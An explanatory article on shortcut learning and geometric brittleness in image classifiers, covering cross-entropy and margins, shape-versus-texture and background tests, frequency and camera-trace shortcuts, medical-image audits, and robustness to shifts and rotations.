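# Shortcut learning and geometric brittleness in image classifiers, and whether training losses can reduce them

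## What shortcuts and geometric brittleness are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which engineers fit to large collections of labelled photographs instead of writing rules for recognising each object. These networks score well on new photographs that resemble the ones they were trained on, but researchers have found two kinds of failure. In shortcut learning, a network may reach the right answer through something that merely accompanies the object, like the grass under a cow. The second kind can conveniently be called geometric brittleness. The network's answer may change when somebody shifts or turns the object, or changes the pixels by an amount too small to see.

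The obvious remedies, gathering different images or designing a different network, take a lot of work. Changing only the training loss, the number that training makes small, would take less. There is some reason to suspect the loss, since Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the standard one is a major cause of such failures. Whether a different loss reduces them is harder to establish, and the answer depends on exactly what the standard loss trains a network to do.

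### From pixels to a loss

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of the next-to-last layer are called features. (Researchers also use "feature" loosely for any property of an image that a network could respond to, as in "shortcut feature" and "stable feature".) The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, called the class's logit. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

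Training starts from random weights. The standard loss for each training image, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Minimising average cross-entropy is standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

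Suppose there are only two classes, labelled +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the network gives a single score, positive for "cow". The output margin, *m*, is the label times the score. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the gap between the two classes. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−m)), as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write it in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*.

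| Output margin | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Rate at which more margin lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At a margin of 0, the network favours neither class. At 2, it classifies the image correctly, but raising the margin to 6 still cuts the loss fiftyfold. Doubling the scores would then take the margin to 12 and the loss to about 0.000006 without changing any predictions. The loss never reaches zero, because e^(−m) is positive for every finite *m*. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) states this more generally for models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. If some setting of the weights classifies every training image correctly, the average loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. Training therefore keeps changing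 the model even after it classifies every training image correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, proves that in linear models this continued training moves the boundary towards the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

The last column matters as much as the loss itself. An image at margin 6 pulls on the score about 200 times more weakly than an image at margin 0. If grass alone gives most cow pictures a margin of 6, those pictures do very little to make the network learn horns and hooves as well, and the network can reduce their remaining loss by putting more weight on grass.

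### Shortcuts and stable features

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal". Three photographs cannot prove that the service used grass as the cue, but these results are what one would expect if it did.

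*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Most later work starts from this definition. The word also refers to the cue that such a rule uses, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The opposite is a stable feature, which Puli and colleagues define as one whose relation to the label does not change from one setting to another. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows by their shape is using a stable feature, while one that relies on the pasture behind them is using a shortcut.

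*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation in the data links the label to something irrelevant to the task, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on that link. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since cows mostly stand on grass. Others come from the way people collect images, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear on all the pictures of one class. Collecting more images in the same way does not remove either kind.

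Calling a cue "irrelevant to the task" is also a judgement. Someone classifying habitats would call the background relevant and the animal spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how researchers use the word "spurious" and finds four reasons for applying it to a cue: the cue is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a person would not use it, or its use does harm. Failure to generalise is the reason that matters for the definitions above, and an experiment can check it.

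But the check needs the right test set. Researchers usually split a collection of images at random into training and test sets, so both follow the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). A feature therefore appears with a label equally often in both sets. If 95% of the cows and none of the other animals stand on grass, a rule that classifies every animal on grass as a cow is right about 95% of the cows in either set.

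Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did very well on test images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had been using position. The original test set could not have shown this, because all three rules score the same there. Only a distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test images, separates them. Beery and colleagues found a natural case in wildlife camera images, where a classifier's error rate was 19% at the sites where its training images were taken and 41% at new sites in the same region.

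Much larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 1,364 multiple-choice questions built around 124 misleading cues. The best model answered 37.1% correctly. The researchers developed the questions from errors that one such model, GPT-4o, had made, so the result shows that the weakness exists but does not measure how often it appears in ordinary use.

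### Two kinds of geometric brittleness

Geometric brittleness, in its everyday sense, is a classifier's sensitivity to changes in the position of the object or the camera. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues cited several reports of networks whose predictions changed completely after a shift of a few pixels or a rotation of the object. Changing the viewpoint is a harder test than rotating the image because it hides some surfaces and reveals others.

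Recent models have improved unevenly. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell if one image was a rotated copy of another, which is a different task from labelling a single image. With quarter and half turns, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated pairs when the images were photographs and 85% when they were sketches. For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, it recognised 70%. They suggest that models rely on recognising the object and have little else to use when the drawing is sparse.

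The evidence on viewpoint changes is bleaker. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify a place after the viewpoint had moved at least 45 degrees around it. None of the 14 open-weight models got more than 31% right, compared with 25% for guessing. At 135 degrees, all the models together got 15% right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they were matching images by some misleading rule.

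The other sense of brittleness concerns how little an image must change to get a different label. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores tie. An image's input margin is its distance to the nearest boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters its label. Researchers measure that length in several ways, including Euclidean distance and the largest change to any one pixel. When the input margin is tiny, someone can find an adversarial example, which is an altered image that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Researchers cannot feasibly compute exact input margins for deep networks, so they search for a nearby boundary point and use its distance as an upper bound.

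A network that tolerates every faint change to the pixels may still fail when the image shifts slightly, and tolerating shifts does not guarantee that it tolerates faint noise. For example, moving a one-pixel-wide white line sideways by one pixel on a black background turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black. This is the largest change a pixel can undergo, although a person sees the same line.

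### Output margin and input margin

Input margin and output margin share a word and measure different things. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, lists a third quantity under the same name, measured in the hidden layers between them. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, give an approximation that shows how input and output margins are connected:

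input margin ≈ (gap between the two scores) ÷ (steepness of that gap)

Steepness here is the size of the gap's gradient with respect to the pixels, which measures how fast the gap changes as the image changes. The formula is exact when the scores are linear in the pixels.

Suppose one network has an output margin of 6 on some image and a steepness of 60, so its input margin is about 0.1. Another has an output margin of 2 and a steepness of 1, so its input margin is about 2. The steep network's cross-entropy is fifty times lower, but its boundary is twenty times nearer to the image. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles both the output margin and the steepness, so it lowers the loss on every correctly classified image without moving the boundary.

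In some networks, the two margins are correlated. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated both margins for a set of networks, mostly ones that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. In most of them, images with a larger gap between the top two logits also tended to lie farther from the boundary, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. In two networks the correlation was much weaker. Even the strong correlations only compare images within a single network, so they do not show that a loss that raises output margins will push the boundary away.

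### Too sensitive and too invariant

In an adversarial example, a change that should not matter alters the network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to the reverse failure, which they call excessive invariance. The image changes enough that a person would put it in a different class, but the network's output stays the same.

To show this, they built a network that can run backwards as well as forwards. Its final layer holds as many numbers as the input image. The first few serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers of a second and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard photograph collection. A search procedure produced nearly the same effect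 in an ordinary network. So the logits held only a small part of what a person would use to tell the classes apart. They argued that cross-entropy gives the network no incentive to include more once the logits predict the label.

A shortcut can produce both faults at once. In another of their experiments, every training image of a handwritten digit had one extra pixel whose position indicated the class. An ordinary network trained on these images classified them all correctly. Without the pixel, it got 74% of the test digits wrong, compared with 90% for random guessing among ten digits. Relying on the pixel made the network far too sensitive to it and nearly insensitive to the digit itself.

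Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that fixing one fault can worsen the other. They altered handwritten digits slightly but meaningfully, for example turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and asked 40 people to label the results. On one set of images that people now read as a different digit, an undefended network's labels matched the human labels 80% of the time. Five networks built to ignore small changes matched them between 27% and 58% of the time. Another network was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly even after any change up to a stated size. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that size, its labels matched the human labels 12% of the time.

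The proof was sound, but it measured distance in pixels, and a small change in pixels can greatly change what an image means. Handwritten digits are an easy case, and networks can achieve unusually wide input margins on them. It is less clear how much of this carries over to photographs. But a wider input margin is not by itself evidence that a network has begun to use the right features.

### What counts as changing the loss

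Geirhos and colleagues list four things that shape the rule a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure. Architecture mattered in the star-and-moon experiment, where the network had separate weights for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image, could not have used that shortcut. Training data mattered in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, where extra training on synthetic examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4%. The optimiser affects the rule through settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

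Strictly, a change of loss keeps the images, labels and network the same and alters only the formula that gradient descent minimises. It can add a regulariser, which is a penalty that favours some solutions over others, or a helper network that exists only to compute the loss. Jacobsen and colleagues used a helper network when they trained their reversible network on the digits with the extra pixel. The error on digits without the pixel fell from 57% to 35%, with architecture and settings unchanged. Ideally the optimiser also stays the same, but in their handwritten-digit experiments, Elsayed and colleagues chose whichever optimiser worked best for each loss, and used different ones for cross-entropy and their own loss.

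Losses that need group labels are a borderline case. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a group as a combination of a class and a spurious attribute, such as "cow on sand". A loss that gives extra weight to rare groups requires someone to record the background of every training image, which adds new information. If accuracy improves, the improvement comes from both the loss and the added information. The losses that Puli and colleagues propose don't need group labels during training. Researchers may still use such labels afterward to choose between trained models, so the team also ran tests without using them for that choice.

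Losses computed on altered copies of the images are the other borderline case. Adversarial training, the best-known example, searches around each training image for the small change that most increases the loss, then trains the classifier to lower the loss on the altered image. This can be described as a new loss on the old images or the old loss on new images, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. If the alterations are shifts and rotations, the engineer also supplies the knowledge that shifts and rotations should not matter, as in ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies to the training set. The loss of Elsayed and colleagues aims for a wide input margin by using the steepness of the scores at the original image. It is strictly a change of loss because it needs no altered copies.

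## Tests of which visual cues trained classifiers use

To show that a new loss reduces shortcut learning, researchers need a way to find out which cues a trained network uses. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal this, as the stars and moons example showed. Researchers usually alter one cue in the test images, keep the rest unchanged as far as possible, and measure how often the network's answers change. It is hard to change only one cue, which is why researchers still argue over the best-known result in the field.

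### Shape against texture

That result comes from pictures in which two cues disagree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, and kept only pictures that all four convolutional networks (CNNs) in the study classified correctly. A style-transfer program then combined the two sets, adjusting each image until its layout matched an object photograph and its small-scale patterns statistically matched a texture picture. This produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

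Each of these images has two defensible answers, and the score counts how often a network or a person gives the one that fits the shape:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias score excludes answers that fit neither cue. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that is standard in this research. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

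The same architecture could learn to rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top five predictions included the correct class 70% of the time. A network can therefore reach fairly high top-five accuracy and a fairly low loss on ImageNet without using the overall shape of objects.

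### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in this test. First, the texture pictures also carried colours and pieces of outlines. If a network answers "chair" for a boat redrawn with the texture of chairs, it may be responding to the chairs' colours or outlines. Second, the program spread the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupied only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions, so this favoured the texture answer whatever the network had learned. Third, the people tested answered by clicking on silhouettes, so anyone who was unsure could match one outline to another.

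Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection was that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it does not need that cue to recognise ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine variation but stops at strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from an alphabetical list of words or pressing a "not clear" button.

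The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. CLIP is a family of models that learn to match pictures with their captions.

| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
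| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |

ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Smoothing should have reduced its accuracy most if it had relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

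The 80% and the 28% are not quite comparable because the alterations differ in strength. On the team's measures, where an untouched photograph scores 1, the smoothing filter left texture at 0.52, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left shape at 0.18. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have reduced performance more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Modern training often includes augmentations that resemble shuffling, so some of the rise from 28% to 62% may come from familiarity with similar images. Comparing networks with people on the same alteration is safer, and that gap, 28% to 76%, is large.

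Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original images. When they asked 88 people to name the cues, agreement on the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shape-bias formula also hides how often a network recognizes neither cue, since a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average, so most answers matched neither.

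The replacement test by Kim and colleagues uses separate pictures of shapes and textures from 20 categories and scores how high the network ranks the correct class among all its answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, which is effectively no preference. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels), leaned towards shape. These numbers depend on the choice of categories, because Kim and colleagues picked ones that people can recognise from one cue alone, such as hourglasses and strawberries. They also validated the test partly by checking that its results matched the effects they expected from various training methods, which is a weak check if those expectations are wrong.

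The four networks did mostly classify those images by texture, but the general claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture over shape no longer looks right. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends on small-scale detail much more than people do, whether that detail is texture or short stretches of contour.

The same architecture can rely on different cues depending on how it is trained and on which images. With the network unchanged, the modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy retained without local shape. The recipe changed the regularisation, augmentation and length of training together, so the gain cannot be credited to any one of them. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, reducing texture caused large losses in performance, as did removing colour on most of their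 medical datasets.

### Backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to separate from objects than texture is from shape, because an object can be cut out of a photograph. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test called ImageNet-9. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from another picture of the same class. In a second, it came from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both versions carry the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

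Xiao and colleagues placed objects from nine broad ImageNet classes on backgrounds taken from other photographs. Networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. The drop was 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why these relied more on backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. On about 35% of the images, a network trained on ordinary photographs classified the original correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background.

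For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. The researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

Newer models still show the effect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They graded each pairing by how closely the pasted object's class is related to the removed object's class, which they measured by comparing the last-layer weights for the two classes in ten trained classifiers. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related pairings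 than on the most related, and CLIP followed the same trend. When six representative models were shown a background with no object pasted in, they named the removed object 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

The steady decline partly reflects how Bersch and colleagues measured distance. The curves looked different when they used distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts. Results also varied between backgrounds. In some scenes of human surroundings, objects were easier to recognise the less related they were to the scene.

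In some of one vision transformer's errors, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer did not. A simple re-ranking of the answers corrected some of these errors. Most of the drop in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object at all, so a better way of combining information from the patches would reverse only part of the drop.

Objects pasted onto new backgrounds look artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used real wildlife photographs in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. Their CounterAnimal collection has about 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with hand-labelled backgrounds. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class whose sentence, such as "A photo of a vulture", matches it most closely. The team ran one CLIP model on all the photographs, kept the animals for which its accuracy changed by more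 than five percentage points between backgrounds, and called the best background "easy" and the worst "hard". For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

Wang and colleagues used one CLIP model to select backgrounds on which it performed poorly, which guaranteed a large gap for that model. It lost 30 points overall. The other 20 CLIP models are better evidence because they were not used for the selection, and all of them lost accuracy, by between 9 and 24 points. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data lost less, but adding more training pictures did not reliably help. Networks trained on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP, but this comparison favours them because the backgrounds were chosen for being difficult for CLIP.

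CLIP's loss rewards matching each picture with its own caption over the captions of other pictures. In one experiment that fine-tuned CLIP models on data with an artificial spurious cue, this loss gave no more protection against relying on the cue than standard supervised training did.

In real photographs, unlike pasted ones, other things can change along with the background. A polar bear on grass may also be farther away or facing another direction. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compares results on CounterAnimal with and without a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps of about 10% and 6% hardly changed, so the background cannot be their only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals, and introduces a test that places each of 33 classes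 in the same set of generated scenes.

### Cues that people do not notice

Researchers can also look for shortcuts among an image's frequencies, which are harder to see than texture or background. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, in which widely spaced waves carry the broad layout and closely spaced ones carry the fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

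*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) describes a network trained on ten ImageNet classes. Given images with only the 10% of frequencies that mattered most for zebras, it still recognised 90% of the zebras, but it also labelled about 12% of the pictures of other things "zebra". This suggests that it was responding more to a pattern than to the animal.

Testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes by removing one frequency at a time from the images would take an estimated 8,500 hours. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to 220 hours with a six-stage search. Each stage samples many random subsets of the frequencies, measures the network's loss on images that contain only those frequencies, and keeps the subsets with the lowest loss for the next stage to divide more finely. The search leaves about 5% of the frequencies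 for each class. If the network still recognises the class well from these, the paper counts the class as having a shortcut.

They found such classes in both convolutional networks and transformers. The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures, and they helped on new test sets that preserve the textures of photographs but hurt on sketches, cartoons and paintings. So a network may do well under a distribution shift because its shortcut still works there. "Shortcut" has a looser meaning here than in the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, since stripes are a real feature of zebras and may be a good cue except in images that leave them out, such as outline drawings.

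Cameras and image software leave even fainter traces in pictures. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for other programs to use. A simple classifier using those features could predict the make of the camera, or how strongly the file was compressed, far more often than chance. To test whether these traces affected object recognition, they classified test pictures by their nearest neighbours among labelled examples. In one version, the examples of the right class had the same compression settings as the test picture. In the other, the examples of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much compression affects the answer.

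A likely explanation is that people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football often have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues tested this explanation by training new networks. They randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often images in the class had that setting. The stronger the link, the more compression influenced the trained network, and under strong links its accuracy on ordinary test images fell. The networks also became better at detecting the camera's make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Models trained with CLIP's loss on captioned photographs, with weaker or stronger links between camera settings and topics, behaved similarly, so neither loss prevented the shortcut.

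Two methods reduced the models' sensitivity to image processing such as compression. Blurring the training images, varying their colours and sometimes converting them to greyscale had a large effect. The other method added one layer to models that were already trained, including CLIP and DINOv2, and trained that layer to hide the compression settings from a second classifier that tried to predict them. This also made the features less sensitive to other kinds of processing. The second method changes the loss, but only for the added layer, and it needs every training image to be labelled with its compression settings.

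### Following a cue through the layers

The tests above treat the network as a whole. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested each layer separately to find how far into the network a cue's influence can still be removed by changing only the activations at the cue's position. They ran a classifier on a picture containing a cue and on a matched copy without it. Then, for one layer at a time, they replaced the first run's activations at that position with those from the second run and let the remaining layers finish. If the scores moved most of the way to those for the cue-free picture, the influence was still removable at that layer.

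The test images came from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, two datasets with deliberate shortcuts in which the cues are backgrounds and accompanying objects. In 86% to 93% of cases, overwriting the cue's position had little effect beyond a certain layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had already spread to other positions. This follows partly from the design of the networks, whose layers mix information across the image. The depth of that layer varied considerably between images, and the influence usually began to spread before it became hard to remove. An audit that inspects only the cue's own position in the late layers could therefore miss the cue's influence.

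Wang and Lu developed a correction for shortcut cues that picks a suitable network layer for each picture and fills in the cue's position from its surroundings. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the network handles worst, rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The correction doesn't change the classifier's weights, but it needs to know where the cue is in every test picture, so it can't be used against a cue that nobody has identified.

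### Medical images

Hidden cues matter most in medicine, where a wrong answer can harm a patient and laypeople can't easily check the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which diagnostic models used the type of scanner, text markers on X-rays, chest drains, or a surgeon's ink marks on the skin. Because a chest drain is a treatment, a model that relies on chest drains finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

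The OSCAR method tests whether a diagnostic model relies on an attribute such as the patient's sex, which a network can detect in a scan even where a clinician cannot. It compares three networks: the model being tested, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. A standard technique produces heat maps of the image regions that contributed to each network's output. OSCAR ranks the regions by importance over the whole test set, then checks whether the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's after adjusting for what both share with the balanced model's. Without that adjustment, two networks could appear similar merely because both use the lungs.

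In the chest X-ray experiment, the diagnosis was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The suspect model was trained on 10,000 X-rays, of which 4,975 were of women with the condition, 4,975 of men without it, 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. The adjusted correlation between the suspect model's ranking and the sex predictor's was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the architecture and how the researchers divided the image. As they added more women without the condition and men with it, the correlation fell towards zero and worst-group accuracy rose. In a similar experiment on Alzheimer's disease, which used brain scans divided into 95 anatomical regions, the correlation was 0.89.

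Achara and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the diagnostic models' features. On X-rays, it scored 0.924 for the biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the balanced one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sex was almost as easy to predict from one model's features as from the other's, although the biased model did much worse on its worst group. Being able to predict an attribute from a network's features is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. The same applies to camera traces, so the nearest-neighbour test is more informative than a test of whether the camera can be predicted.

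The researchers created the imbalance themselves, so these experiments show that the audit can detect a strong shortcut, but not how often hospital models have one.

### Causes and unsuspected cues

A well-controlled test can establish that a network relies on a particular cue and roughly how much its accuracy depends on that cue, but not why the network relies on it. Two downloaded models usually differ in much more than their loss, so attributing a shortcut to the loss requires training networks that differ only in the loss. Stojnić and colleagues found that models trained on a larger version of ImageNet, where compression and class are more closely linked, were more sensitive to compression. But the two collections also differ in other respects, so the evidence that this link causes the sensitivity depends on the networks they trained themselves.

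Most of these tests are also limited because they begin with a cue that someone already suspects. CLIP looked unusually robust for years partly because the available tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. *From What to How* (2025) describes a more open-ended search, which flags internal components of CLIP that contribute more than expected to a confident answer. A person then looks at the pictures that activate them. The search found over 220 failures, including ones caused by text in the image and by ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but was much worse with ambiguous names and text. Even this search depends on a person recognising what the flagged pictures have in common, so it helps little when they share something hard to see, such as a compression setting.

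## Tests of movement, viewpoint and distance to the decision boundary

The tests in the previous section change what a picture contains. Tests of geometric brittleness instead move the contents, or look for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the network's answer. Most search for an image that the network gets wrong, so the result depends on how good the search is.

### Shifting and turning the image

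In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They chose the movement for each image in four ways. The mildest was a single random movement. "Worst of 10" tried ten random movements and kept the one the network handled worst. Grid search tried 775 combinations of angle and shift, and counted the image as misclassified if the network got any of them wrong. Gradient search started from a random movement and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss fastest.

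The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50.

| Movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random movement | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
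| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both collections of photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as one random movement, and the worst of ten random movements did far more. Gradient search stops at a nearby peak of the loss, even if there are higher ones elsewhere. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, for handwritten digits, large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. Searches over pixels have less trouble because different starting points tend to lead to peaks of similar height. A movement has only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, which seems to leave few ways around a low peak but also makes it practical to search a grid of movements. The grid had only five values for each shift, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower still.

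Turning or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers trained and tested networks on images with a wide black border, so that the whole picture stayed in view. Grid search still cut accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 15%.

The usual remedy is to train on randomly moved copies of the images. This nearly solved the problem for handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under grid search from 3% to 59%. On ImageNet the same figure rose only from 31% to 33%, while accuracy on unmoved images fell from 76% to 66%. Engstrom and colleagues then made ten randomly moved copies of each training image and trained on the copy with the highest loss. Accuracy under grid search reached 53% on ImageNet and 69% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmoved images hardly fell, but training took about six times as long.

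This is a borderline case of changing the loss, because the engineer chooses the movements. But both methods used the same network and drew from the same range of movements, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the loss. Training on random copies lowers the average loss over the movements, while the other method lowers something nearer to the maximum. On ImageNet, their results differed by about 20 percentage points. Taking a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies of each test image added a few more points, bringing the best result to 56%.

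### The smallest movement that changes the answer

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, used an algorithm called ManiFool to measure how far an image must move before the classifier's answer changes, which accuracy over a fixed range of movements does not show. Transforming an image gradually traces a path through the space of possible images. To measure turns, shifts and changes of scale in a common unit, they used the length of the shortest such path, divided by a measure of the image's overall size.

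ManiFool finds the pixel change that would most quickly close the score gap between the current class and a rival. It then finds the geometric transformation that best approximates that change, applies a little of it, and repeats the process until the label changes. It does this for several likely rivals and keeps the smallest transformation.

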